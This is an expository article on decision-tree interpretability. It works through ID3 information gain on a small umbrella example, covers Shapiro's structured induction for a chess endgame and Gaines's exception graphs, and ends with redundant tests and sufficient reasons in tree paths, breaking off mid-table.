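# Interpretable Decision Trees over Learned and Symbolic Tests

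## What a decision tree is and what it means to read or audit one

A decision tree is a procedure for sorting cases into classes through a series of questions, in which each answer determines the next question. Triage charts and botanical keys have this form. In machine learning, the term usually means a tree that a program has built from examples whose classes are already known, a process called induction. Hunt, Marin and Stone described an early program of this kind in 1966, and J. R. Quinlan developed a successor named ID3 in 1979. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) explains how this family of programs works.

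A decision tree starts at a node called the root. The root and every other inner node hold a test, a question with two or more possible answers, and have one branch for each answer. A leaf holds a class. To classify a case, one answers the test at the root, follows the matching branch, and repeats this until a leaf gives the prediction. The tests and answers along the way make up the path. Each path is a chain of conditions ending in a class, so one can write it as an if-then rule, and a tree with five leaves becomes five rules.

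This is why trees have a reputation for being self-explanatory. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, describe each path as a human-readable rule that supports audit and documentation. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) goes further, counting any tree as human-understandable if it tests one attribute at a time and sends each case down one path. Whether the reputation is deserved depends on the size of the tree, what determines the result of each test, and what the reader wants to do with the rule.

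### Building a tree by hand

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis prompted by induced chess rules that people could not read, introduces ID3 with a tree small enough to check on paper. The decision is whether to use an umbrella. There are three attributes: the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether the person is sheltered, and whether the person is already soaked. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible situations, and only one of them calls for the umbrella. Shapiro's tree comes out as these rules:

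- If the weather is dry, leave the umbrella.
- If it is blustery, leave it.
- If it is wet and you are sheltered, leave it.
- If it is wet, you have no shelter and you are soaked, leave it.
- If it is wet, you have no shelter and you are still dry, use it.

A program has to find this tree without knowing the answer in advance, and most of the work lies in choosing which test to put at each node. ID3 chooses by information gain, the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty about the class. For a node holding $p$ cases of one class and $n$ of the other, the uncertainty in bits (the entropy) is

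$$I(p,n) = -\frac{p}{p+n}\log_2\frac{p}{p+n} - \frac{n}{p+n}\log_2\frac{n}{p+n}$$

Entropy is zero when all the cases belong to one class and 1 when two classes are evenly split. A test's gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups the test creates, with each group weighted by its share of the cases.

The root of the umbrella tree has one "use" among 12 situations, so its entropy is $I(1,11) \approx 0.414$ bits. (Shapiro's example file has only five rows, which use a dash for "any value" and overlap; this count includes each distinct situation once.) Splitting on weather gives three groups of four. The dry and blustery groups are all "leave it" and have zero entropy. The wet group has one "use" in four, an entropy of 0.811, and a weight of one third. The average is therefore 0.270, and the gain is 0.414 − 0.270 ≈ 0.143 bits. Splitting on shelter gives two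 groups of six. One is pure, and the other has one "use" in six and an entropy of 0.650, so the gain is 0.414 − 0.325 ≈ 0.089 bits. Splitting on soaked gives the same counts and the same gain. Weather has the largest gain, so the program splits on it and repeats the calculation inside the wet group, the only one still mixed.

| Cases at the node | Entropy | Gain: weather | Gain: sheltered | Gain: soaked |
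|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.414 | 0.143 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 4 wet | 0.811 | none left | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 2 wet and unsheltered | 1.000 | none left | none left | 1.000 |

The two remaining tests tie at the second node. Shapiro's tree uses "sheltered" there, but "soaked" would have worked equally well. So even in this tiny case the data do not determine a single tree, and a reader who takes the order of the questions as a fact about umbrellas would be inferring too much. The choice of root does affect how many questions a person needs. Asking about weather first takes 1.5 questions on average over the 12 situations, while asking about shelter first takes about 1.67, although both trees have the same number of leaves and give the same advice.

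Quinlan discusses a known bias in information gain, which favours attributes with many values because finer groups tend to look purer. In a medical task, it selected the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, which specialists judged less relevant than other attributes. One remedy is to divide the gain by the information in the answer itself, which is 1.585 bits for three equally common kinds of weather and 1 bit for shelter's yes/no answer. This shrinks weather's lead over shelter to 0.090 against 0.089.

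The umbrella tree covers every possible situation, so it can't be wrong about a new one. Real training sets are only samples, so trees built from them have to generalise. In one of Quinlan's chess tasks, trees built from a fifth of 715 distinct position descriptions classified over 84% of the rest correctly. Errors in the data also affect the tree. Quinlan's standard example has 14 Saturday mornings and a correct tree of eight nodes, but if the class of a single morning is changed, the smallest correct tree has twelve. Someone reading the larger tree would find clear conditions that exist only because of a clerical mistake.

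### Who answers the tests

The tests in the umbrella tree are symbolic, which means each answer follows from recorded facts by an explicit definition, as with "age over 40". A learned test gets its answer from a trained model. If a neural network used street camera images to determine whether the weather is wet, the five printed rules would stay the same, but a large computation would determine whether one of their words applies. Some learned tests have no descriptive name. In *DecisioNet* (2022), a small neural network at each branching point outputs a binary value that selects the branch.

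Trees also differ in how they route cases. With hard routing, each case follows exactly one path to a leaf. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (2023) describes soft routing, in which every case goes fractionally to all the leaves and the prediction is an average over leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. That probability is the product of the branch probabilities along the path. If an umbrella tree gave 0.7 for wet, 0.8 for unsheltered and 0.9 for not soaked, the "use" leaf would get a weight of 0.504, and the four other leaves would share the remaining 0.496. Giving only the "use" path as the reason for the prediction would therefore omit leaves that carry almost half the weight.

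Designers use soft routing because it makes the tree differentiable, so they can train it with the same gradient methods as neural networks. Some methods compromise between soft and hard routing. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026), which describes a chip for predicting low blood sugar, replaces the full sum with a sample of random root-to-leaf walks. Each walk is a readable path, but the forecast still combines several of them.

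### The argument for trees, and the doubt about them

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for using models of this kind. It compares building a model whose own form people can follow with training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. The second model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which. Even if the outputs always matched, the explanation could still misdescribe how the original works. For example, a recidivism model might use age and criminal history but not race. Since race is correlated with both in the data, an imitation could reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant who read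 that rule would be misled about how the model made its prediction.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule list that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences had similar error rates. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. This is good evidence that opacity did not improve accuracy in that case. It is weaker evidence about images and other raw data, where deep networks have large advantages and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define.

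The argument is mostly about faithfulness, and it doesn't show that any particular tree is easy to read. Rudin is open about this: standard tree-building programs choose tests one at a time and might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. The proposed cure is to search for the model that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

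With $\lambda = 0.01$ and size measured in leaves, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best such tree is computationally hard in general, though algorithms have solved useful instances. Rudin also expects that many different models will often be about equally accurate, and welcomes this because an expert can then pick the most readable one.

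Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) dispute the conclusion about second models in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They point out that people rely on explanations from human experts that don't match how the experts actually reached their judgements. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw a map of the image regions that had influenced it. But an explanation that helps a doctor decide when to trust an output can still be useless to someone who needs to establish which attributes the system used, and Rudin's objection fully applies for that purpose.

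Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretable" covers several distinct properties and that no class of model, trees included, has them intrinsically. One property is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton notes that for trees this can refer to the whole tree or to a single path, since the size of the tree can grow much faster than the length of a path. A full binary tree of depth 20 has over a million leaves, yet any one case meets only 20 tests. A person could follow one case through it, though tediously, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. A deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

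Another of Lipton's properties is decomposability, meaning that each part of the model makes sense on its own. A node that picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this standard, but one that compares an anonymous or heavily processed variable with 0.37 does not, even if the path is short. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) also distinguishes an interpretable model structure from interpretable variables, and requires both.

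Clear variables and a traceable path may still not be enough to make a tree understandable. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) gives the example of two classes separated by the line $y = x$. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time can only make horizontal and vertical cuts, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase, and each step adds more rules. Every rule accurately describes what the tree does, but none conveys that the class depends on which coordinate is larger.

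In practice, researchers mostly deal with Lipton's objection by keeping trees small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees to secure simulatability, and *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) ties their interpretability to limits on features, nodes and depth. These conventions are sensible, but limiting a tree's depth doesn't measure whether anyone understands it. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning and found that rule sets and trees were the dominant form of explanation, but few studies involved human subjects.

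### Reading one decision, auditing a whole model

Lipton's two kinds of size correspond to two tasks, explaining one decision and auditing the whole model. A person who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs to read only one path. Rudin describes a credit model with hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, but an applicant only has to see the one that applied, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. An auditor who wants to know whether the model ever treats people improperly has to consider all the grounds, including those that no applicant has triggered yet. Sheh and Monteath call explanations of particular decisions "justification" and broader explanations "teaching", and find that the literature largely neglects teaching.

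*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies nine queries about classifiers over yes/no facts. Three explain a decision, for instance by listing changes that would reverse it. Six check the classifier's general behaviour, for instance whether a higher income could ever turn a granted loan into a refusal. For decision trees, algorithms can answer all nine in time polynomial in the size of the tree. For random forests (many trees taking a majority vote) and neural networks, none of the nine has such an algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) likewise ranks trees as strictly easier to query in such ways than neural networks.

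These results favour trees for auditing by machine, which is not quite the same as being readable. Decision lists, the general form of Rudin's three-rule model, fail all nine queries in Audemard and colleagues' analysis, yet a three-rule list is easy to audit, because the results describe how the work grows as models get large. Some questions about a single decision are also hard to answer for trees. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) reports that finding the smallest set of facts that fixes a tree's prediction for one case is NP-complete. The path to a prediction may contain more facts than are needed. In the umbrella tree, for example, being soaked is enough to rule out the umbrella, whatever the weather and shelter.

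Some audits need only the attributes' names. Veskoukis and Kalles used a language model, with human checks, to extract 1,749 attributes from the abstracts of decision-tree papers and sort them into categories relevant to European and US privacy law. They counted 278 as health or clinical data and 179 as data about children. A check like this works when "age" means the recorded age. If a network estimates age from a photograph, the auditor can't tell from the name alone what information the tree uses.

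So there are three questions to put to any tree that someone offers as an explanation.

Whether a person can follow the rule depends on the reader as well as on the number of nodes, and it has to be judged separately for one path and for the whole tree.

If a hard-routed tree makes the predictions itself, its rule describes what the system computes by construction. If the tree was trained to imitate another model, an auditor has to measure fidelity, the share of cases on which the two give the same output. Even when fidelity is high, the rule may not reflect how the model reaches its outputs, as Rudin's race example shows. A soft-routed tree computes a weighted sum over many paths, so a single printed path describes only part of the computation.

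Auditing a decision tree includes checking whether each test detects what its label says. An auditor can look up the definition of a symbolic test, but has to examine the model's behaviour to check a learned one. For example, the street-camera network might have learned to answer "wet" whenever it detects open umbrellas, because wet streets and open umbrellas nearly always appeared together in its training pictures. The tree's rule would still be short and describe exactly how the tree combines the answers from its tests, so reading the rule would not reveal the fault. To find it, the auditor would have to show the network a dry street full of parasols.

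## Chess endgames and the correct trees that experts could not read

Chess endgames let us judge whether people can read a tree separately from whether the tree is correct. With three or four pieces left on the board, a computer can work out the true value of every legal position by starting from positions whose outcome is settled and working backwards through the moves that lead to them. A position is won for White if White is to move and at least one move reaches a won position, or if Black is to move and every move reaches one. The result is a lookup table for the whole endgame. A tree induced from the full table has no unseen positions to misclassify, so if chess experts can't use it, inaccuracy isn't the reason.

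Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, traces ID3 to a 1978 programming exercise for a graduate class at Stanford, based on a problem from Edinburgh that seemed too complex to program by conventional means. Quinlan, who was visiting from Sydney and had once worked as Hunt's assistant, had a program that solved it by the end of term. One use Michie saw for such programs was to compress giant lookup tables into compact rules that would also explain the endgame.

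One ID3 tree, built from all the positions of an endgame, was entirely correct and efficient to run, but chess experts could not understand it. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines reprints Michie's verdict, as Quinlan quoted it in 1991, that the tree had no scattered glimmers of sense, "just a total blackout". The passage doesn't name the endgame, but it may be rook against knight. In a project report appended to Shapiro's thesis, two students describe Quinlan's tree for that ending as inscrutable even to experts, and too large and disorganised to memorise.

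Other formats had the same problem. In 1977, Don Beal wrote a correct and very fast table of 48 rules for king and pawn against king, a simpler ending, but Shapiro calls it completely opaque to human inspection.

### Michie's criterion

Michie and Quinlan both held that a structure like the blackout tree does not count as knowledge, because a description must be correct and computable, and a person must be able to absorb and use it. Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, turned this into a standard. A representation is "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and can check it by mentally applying it to any given example. Shapiro thought almost all computer programs of the day failed the mental check.

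In Michie's account, an expert reviewing induced rules must be able to check them mentally, and the rules must also make sense to the expert. The mental check is close to what Lipton later called simulatability. Understanding the rules requires more than this, because someone can follow a chain of tests to the right answer without seeing why those tests establish it.

The concern was partly practical. Shapiro retells the case of the Hoogovens steel mill, where output dropped in 1975 after the mill installed a highly automated control system, falling below that of plants with traditional controls. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs, so they waited until something was clearly going wrong and then stepped in too late.

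### Splitting an endgame into named parts

Information gain does not measure whether neighbouring tests belong to the same idea, so on a large problem an ID3 tree can jump from one theme to another. To address this, Shapiro developed structured induction with Tim Niblett, in which a chess expert divides the problem before ID3 is run.

The expert first lists the features that matter most to the decision, and a programmer decides which of them a short piece of code can compute directly. The expert breaks each of the others into further features, and they continue until the programmer can code everything at the lowest level. They then build the trees from the bottom up. For each sub-problem, the expert supplies example positions with their answers, ID3 induces a small tree, and the expert looks for a position that the tree will get wrong. Any counterexample goes into the training set, and ID3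 runs again. If two positions have identical features but different answers, either an answer is wrong or a feature is faulty or missing. Once the expert is satisfied, the small tree is named, and the tree above it can use it as a single test. No tree could use more than seven attributes, and Shapiro tried to keep the code for each attribute to one screen.

The main trial was an ending in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. The pawn is one step from becoming a queen, so White wins unless Black can delay that step and use the delay to its advantage. White can win 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro consulted five chess books and found no mention of this ending.

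The finished solution has nine sub-problems, counting the top-level decision, and a separate tree for each. The top tree asks up to five questions in order and stops at the first yes:

| Question | If yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Is there a simple delay to queening the pawn? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the queening square? | Not won | 36,081 |
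| Is the white king in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Is there a good delayed skewer threat? | Not won | 101 |
| (No to all five) | Won | 108,434 |

A skewer is an attack along a line that forces the king to step aside and abandon the piece behind it. In a delayed skewer, Black must first drive the king onto that line with a check.

The second question contains most of the chess knowledge. "A simple delay" refers to another tree, which tests whether Black threatens mate, whether the white king is on the queening square, whether it is in check, whether Black threatens a double attack, and whether moving the black king would uncover a check. Four of those five questions are answered by further trees. The hierarchy ends in 36 symbolic tests on the board. A programmer wrote the code for each test, using about fifteen statements on average. In a chess evaluator from 2025, a language model writes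 this code.

Building the trees separately creates some redundancy. The tree for a king in check tests again whether White can safely capture the rook, although the top tree has already removed every position where that is possible. The repeated test classifies none of the 34,062 positions that reach it, and it makes sense only to someone reading that tree alone.

### Size was not the difference

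For comparison, Shapiro had ID3 build trees for the whole problem from the 36 bottom-level tests, without the expert's division. The 209,718 positions reduce to 3,196 distinct combinations of test results, so ID3 could use all of them. It produced 50 trees, all correct, with an average of 95.6 nodes. The structured solution, which was meant for people to read, is larger, with 108 nodes across its nine trees. Gaines gives the figure as 122, but the trees printed in the thesis add up to 108.

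The same thing happened with king and pawn against king, where the structured trees total 83 nodes and one of the smallest undivided trees has 79.

So the number of nodes can't explain a difference in readability, if there is one. The structured trees do have a simpler shape. At each test, every answer but one ends the tree, so a reader follows a single chain and never has to remember a branch for later. The chains are short, and each has a name that a chess player can connect to an idea. The structured trees took only slightly more computation to run, with the undivided trees needing 15.5% less on average.

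The expert's division also added information about the endgame, which reduced the number of examples needed. The nine sub-problems took 61 examples in total to solve fully correctly, while the undivided problem took about 175. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the division, the resulting trees classified 72.1% of positions correctly on average, compared with 62% for answering "won" every time.

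### Finding the mistakes

Shapiro's team built the structured solution from experts' examples, before the lookup table for this ending existed. That allowed a strict test afterwards. Two students at the University of Illinois and Shapiro, none of them a strong player, produced the first version. Danny Kopec, a US master and former Scottish champion, then supplied groups of positions chosen to break it and exposed 23 bugs. Shapiro saved the trees at four stages and checked them all against the table once it was ready:

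| Examples so far | Positions wrong out of 209,718 |
|---|---|
| 101 | 1,918 |
| 181 | 227 |
| 261 | 69 |
| 364 | 15 |

The 364 examples include 39 duplicates. The first stage took about four person-weeks and left errors on under 1% of positions. Removing nearly all of those errors took six more person-weeks.

Shapiro corrected the final 15 errors using a feature called self-commenting, which Michie had proposed. Each test includes its question in English and a text for each possible answer. As the program classifies a position, it prints each question and answer in the order it reaches them, indented by level, so the trace shows the path the program actually took. The corrections took Shapiro under two hours, and he estimates that similarly subtle errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long. Nobody ran a comparison, so some of that gain may have come from knowing the rules better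 by then.

With the white king on g8, the black king on c7 and the rook on d4, the full trace goes through twelve basic questions before concluding that White does not win. Ivan Bratko, a visiting researcher, suggested leaving out tests that the verdict does not depend on, which reduces the explanation to four facts. The black king controls the square from which the rook will attack, it is not in the rook's way, the new queen would not attack it, and the white king is on an edge but not on a8. Together these imply that a double attack delays the queening. Shapiro warns that a reader who has a slightly different rule in mind may need one of the omitted tests.

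Checking the trees against the table also exposed a mistake in the table. It listed one position as won for White, with the white king on a3, the black king on a1 and Black's rook on b8. White's pawn can capture the rook and promote, but a new queen or rook stalemates Black, and a bishop or knight is too weak to win. The table's program was written on the assumption that White could always avoid stalemate by choosing a rook.

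### Right answers for the wrong reason

Reading the traces revealed a fault that no accuracy check would have found. With the white king on a8 behind its own pawn, the black king on c7 and the rook on h8, White is checkmated. The tree correctly classified this position as "not won", but gave as its reason that the king on a8 delays the pawn's promotion. In another checkmate, with the white king on a1, the black king on a3 and the rook on h1, the reason was that check delays promotion. Both reasons are wrong because the game is already over and the pawn cannot promote.

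Shapiro had supplied a test for checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other tests already put every mate in the right class. The experts weren't troubled at first, because they don't normally look for checkmate when they judge an endgame like this. Shapiro came to see the omission as a serious defect in a system that provides explanations, and proposed letting experts impose conditions on the induction, such as requiring the rule to include the checkmate test.

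The problem was the meaning of a label. The program's definition of "a good delay because the white king is on a8" includes some positions that a chess player would never describe that way. The people who specified the definition missed the mismatch, even though every test was symbolic and anyone could look up its code. Rudin's objection to imitation models doesn't apply here, because the tree did reach its verdict by the path in the trace.

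Other labels have more obvious weaknesses. One test checks whether "a very simple pattern" applies. Its code covers a stalemate, a delayed skewer and a perpetual check, which have little in common except that the other tests missed them. In the king-and-pawn ending, where the team had a lookup table from the start, they often altered a test's code to fix a single wrong position. Shapiro admits that the resulting tests were cumbersome and internally opaque. The trees stayed short and tidy because the difficulty had moved into the tests' code. When one test in the rook ending grew to 55 lines, Shapiro instead split it into a sub-problem with five smaller tests. This made the total slightly longer but put the logic in a tree where a reader could see it.

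### Whether anyone measured readability

Shapiro describes the improved understandability of the rules as the most important result of the thesis, but reports no test on readers in that passage. A table elsewhere rates the methods' brain-compatibility as "poor" for undivided induction from a table, "good" for structured induction from a table and "excellent" for structured induction from an expert's examples. No scoring procedure is given there, so the ratings look like Shapiro's own judgements.

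The thesis also concludes that people can process trees if they are linear and no more than about seven tests long. But Shapiro had set the limit of seven in advance, so the experiments could not have shown that eight would be too many. Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, the Illinois students, were more careful in their appendix. They preferred structured trees for intelligibility, but knew of no evidence that people could not understand more general ones.

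There is some indirect evidence. Kopec compared three formats of the same trace and preferred the shortest, but this is one master's opinion of the output and provides little evidence about the rules. Shapiro began the project knowing nothing about this endgame and by the end could discuss its complexities with Kopec on equal terms. But Shapiro had spent months building the trees, while a newcomer would only read the finished ones.

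An appendix restates the rules in English as a possible teaching manual, but the English version omits the stalemate test. More seriously, its rule for whether Black can soon attack the queening square joins conditions with "and" where the tree means "or". Read literally, the rule requires the black king to be on both the a-file and the eighth rank. The tree's answer is yes for 27,677 positions, and a student following the manual would answer no for nearly all of them. Trying the manual on a few positions would probably have exposed the error. The hand-made translation was in effect a second model that matched the tree poorly, although the tree itself was supposed to be readable.

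The best evidence from the period that a reader accepted induced rules comes from soybean diseases. Michie reports that a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, wrote diagnostic rules that were 83% accurate on 376 new cases, while rules induced from 307 examples were more than 99% accurate. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his reference material. He could use rules he had not written, but their accuracy may have persuaded him more than their clarity. Gaines adds that few others have repeated the experience. To test whether structured trees are easier to read, people who had no part in building them would need to work through structured and unstructured trees on the same positions. Later controlled studies made this kind of comparison with other trees and rules.

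### Gaines's exception graphs

Gaines doubts that Shapiro's trees meet the standard. Gaines finds the nine small trees fairly difficult to understand individually and incomprehensible when joined into one, and blames the tree format, which has to repeat the same tests on several branches whenever different conditions lead to the same result.

The alternative is a graph of rules with exceptions, which starts with a default conclusion. If a condition attached to the default holds, a new conclusion replaces it, and that conclusion may have exceptions of its own. The last conclusion reached along a path is the answer. Gaines demonstrates this on a small rook-against-knight problem with 647 cases, for which a standard program derives 15 rules from the ID3 tree. The exception graph can be written as one long sentence: the game is safe unless the black king, the knight and the rook are in line,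 the rook bears on both the king and the knight, and certain distances between the pieces hold. The default alone covers 613 of the cases.

Gaines then used the Induct program to build an exception graph for the pawn-and-rook ending directly from the 3,196 combinations of test results, without Shapiro's division into sub-problems. The graph was about as simple as one made by merging the nine expert-defined parts. The two graphs also had similar top levels, although the rarer exceptions lower down matched only loosely. This weakens the case for structured induction, because it suggests that a better format could provide much of the simplicity that Shapiro got from the experts' hierarchy.

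Induct still depended on the experts, because it worked with the 36 tests that Shapiro's team had defined, and those already contain ideas such as a special opposition between the kings or a renewed skewer. Gaines accepts this and concludes that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the tests and less in how they had grouped them. The two contributions are hard to separate, however, because Shapiro would not have known how to find an adequate set of tests without dividing the problem first. Gaines also judges that a person could absorb the new graph, but did not test this with readers. A format built on exceptions also makes a single decision harder to explain, because the reader can't rely on a "not won" clause without checking every exception attached to it.

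Researchers later tried to automate the experts' part. Stephen Muggleton's program Duce proposed sub-problems for the same ending under a person's control. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, count it among the first fully successful algorithms for structuring a problem automatically. Duce was much faster than Shapiro's team, but its solution had 13 sub-problems and 553 rules, making it more than ten times the size of the exception graphs, according to Gaines.

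Experts may not have names for the concepts in harder endings. Michie and Hayes-Michie took a long winning line from an ending with two bishops against a queen and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide it into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public.

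## Redundant tests in trees from textbooks and public datasets

Bratko suggested leaving out of the chess traces any test that the verdict did not depend on. Logicians have since defined this idea exactly and developed fast algorithms for applying it to trees. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) used this work to look for unnecessary tests in textbook examples and in trees trained on public datasets, and found some in most of the trees they checked.

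### Sufficient reasons

One rule in the umbrella tree is "if it is wet and you are sheltered, leave the umbrella". The tree tests the weather first, so the rule has to begin with "wet". But a sheltered person also leaves the umbrella when it is dry or blustery, so being sheltered is enough to determine the advice.

To state this in general, let $\kappa(x)$ be the class that the tree gives to a case $x$, and let $v$ be the case to explain. A set $S$ of features fixes the prediction if

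$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

In words, every possible case that matches $v$ on the features in $S$ gets the same class. $S$ is a sufficient reason if it has this property and would lose it if we dropped any one feature. A sufficient reason is also called an "abductive explanation" or a "prime-implicant explanation". A path is redundant if it tests a feature that a sufficient reason does not need.

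| Path in the umbrella tree | Advice | Sufficient reason | Redundant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Leave | Dry | None |
| Blustery | Leave | Blustery | None |
| Wet, sheltered | Leave | Sheltered | Weather |
| Wet, unsheltered, soaked | Leave | Soaked | Weather, shelter |
| Wet, unsheltered, not soaked | Use | All three | None |

Two of the five paths are redundant, and they cover 3 of the 12 possible situations. Reordering the tests doesn't help. If the tree tested shelter, then soaking, then weather, three of its five paths would be redundant.

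A single case can also have several sufficient reasons. For someone who is sheltered and already soaked on a dry day, each of those three facts is enough to rule out the umbrella, but the path tests only the weather. Izza and colleagues mostly look for reasons among the tests on the path, because those reasons hold for every case that follows it.

A tree from a textbook by Zhou is even smaller. It separates crosses from circles with two tests, one on each coordinate. If $y$ is over 0.73, the answer is "cross". Otherwise the answer is "cross" if $x$ is over 0.64 and "circle" if not. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, point out that a case with a low $y$ and a high $x$ is a cross because of $x$ alone, so one of the tree's three paths includes a redundant test.

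The extra test is harmless in these examples, but it can also mislead. Izza and colleagues analyse a published tree that uses the COMPAS data to predict whether someone will be rearrested. It predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. For people aged 25 or under, it also predicts rearrest if they have a juvenile record or if they have two or three priors. A 20-year-old with two priors and no juvenile record therefore follows a path that lists "no juvenile crimes" as a condition for predicting rearrest. This person could easily conclude that a clean juvenile record had counted against them. But the prediction would be the same with a juvenile record, because being 25 or under with two or three priors is a sufficient reason for it. Three of the tree's five paths have a redundant test.

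### Functions for which every tree is redundant

One might hope that a better learning program would find a tree without this problem. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions no such tree exists. Suppose there are $m$ yes/no features, and the class is 1 whenever at least one of them is "yes":

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_m) = x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \dots \vee x_m$$

Whichever feature the tree tests first, a "yes" settles the class and a "no" leaves the same problem with $m-1$ features. The same holds at every later node, so any tree that computes $f$ correctly without useless splits is a single chain. The longest path to class 1 has $m-1$ "no" answers followed by one "yes". The final "yes" is a sufficient reason by itself, so the path is $m$ times as long as the reason, and $m$ can be as large as we like.

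Zhou's tree is this construction with $m=2$. The umbrella tree is essentially the case $m=3$, since you leave the umbrella if it isn't wet, you are sheltered, or you are soaked. Rudin's remedy of penalizing each extra leaf doesn't remove the redundancy, because the chain is already the smallest tree that gets every case right.

The theorem does not cover how often cases follow the long path. If all combinations of answers are equally common, half of the cases leave the chain at the first question, and the average case needs fewer than two questions. Long redundant paths are common when each "yes" is rare, as in a checklist of unusual symptoms, because a positive case is then about equally likely to leave the chain at any point.

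Some trees have no redundant tests. For example, a tree that checks whether two switches are in the same position needs both tests on every path. Izza and colleagues show that a tree has no redundancy only if every path is itself a sufficient reason, and they argue that few functions allow this.

### Shrinking a path

Removing the redundant tests from a path is straightforward:

1. Fix every feature that the path tests to the values the path allows.
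2. Free one of these features, so that it can take any value.
3. Walk down the tree from the root. At a node that tests a fixed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path. At any other node, follow every branch.
4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different class, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature on the path. The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

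Each walk visits a node at most once, so the running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, or $O(|\mathcal{T}| \times |\mathcal{F}|)$.

For a small tree, it is easier to compare the path with each path that ends in a different class and list the features on which the two conflict. A sufficient reason has to keep at least one feature from each list. For the umbrella path "wet, unsheltered, soaked", the only path that ends in a different class is the one to "use", and the two conflict only on "soaked", so "soaked" alone is the sufficient reason.

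The algorithm returns a reason that can't be cut further, but a shorter one may exist. In a tree for the insurance dataset coil2000, one path with ten tests has 39 sufficient reasons, some with two features and some with four. Which one the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it frees the features. Finding one with the fewest features is the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier, which no known algorithm solves quickly for every tree.

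| Task for a decision tree | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Check whether given facts fix the class | Polynomial |
| Find one sufficient reason | Polynomial |
| List every minimal set of features that could change the class | Polynomial |
| Check whether two trees always agree | Polynomial |
| Find a reason with the fewest features | NP-hard |
| List every sufficient reason | Can take exponential time |

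The last row concerns the number of reasons a single case can have. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) describes a tree with seven yes/no features in which one case has eight reasons. Each reason consists of the seventh feature plus one feature from each of three pairs. Each additional pair adds six nodes to the tree and doubles the number of reasons.

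*ExplAIner* (2026) proves that FOIL, a logical language for querying classifiers, has no formula that picks out the shortest reasons in every decision tree. The proof uses trees in which a case has exactly two reasons, one made of the first $n$ features and the other of the remaining $p$. The shorter reason is the smaller group, and no FOIL formula can identify it for all $n$ and $p$.

Trees still compare well with other rule formats. According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), a person can read a sufficient reason directly off a rule if the rule has no redundant conditions and does not overlap with any rule for another class. Without those guarantees, finding even one sufficient reason for a decision list is computationally hard.

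### How common redundancy is

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. One, Interpretable AI (IAI), is designed to learn interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. The other, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), had no depth limit and often grew much deeper trees, even with pruning. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's were redundant. The 2020 paper reports the same averages, but for 80 datasets.

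The averages hide large differences between datasets. (The ITI rows come from the 2020 paper, because the 2022 table for ITI repeats the IAI results.)

| Dataset | Program | Paths | Redundant paths | Possible cases they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | IAI | 22 | 86% | 89% |
| Car evaluation | ITI | 29 | 65% | 41% |
| Mushrooms | IAI | 20 | 80% | 44% |
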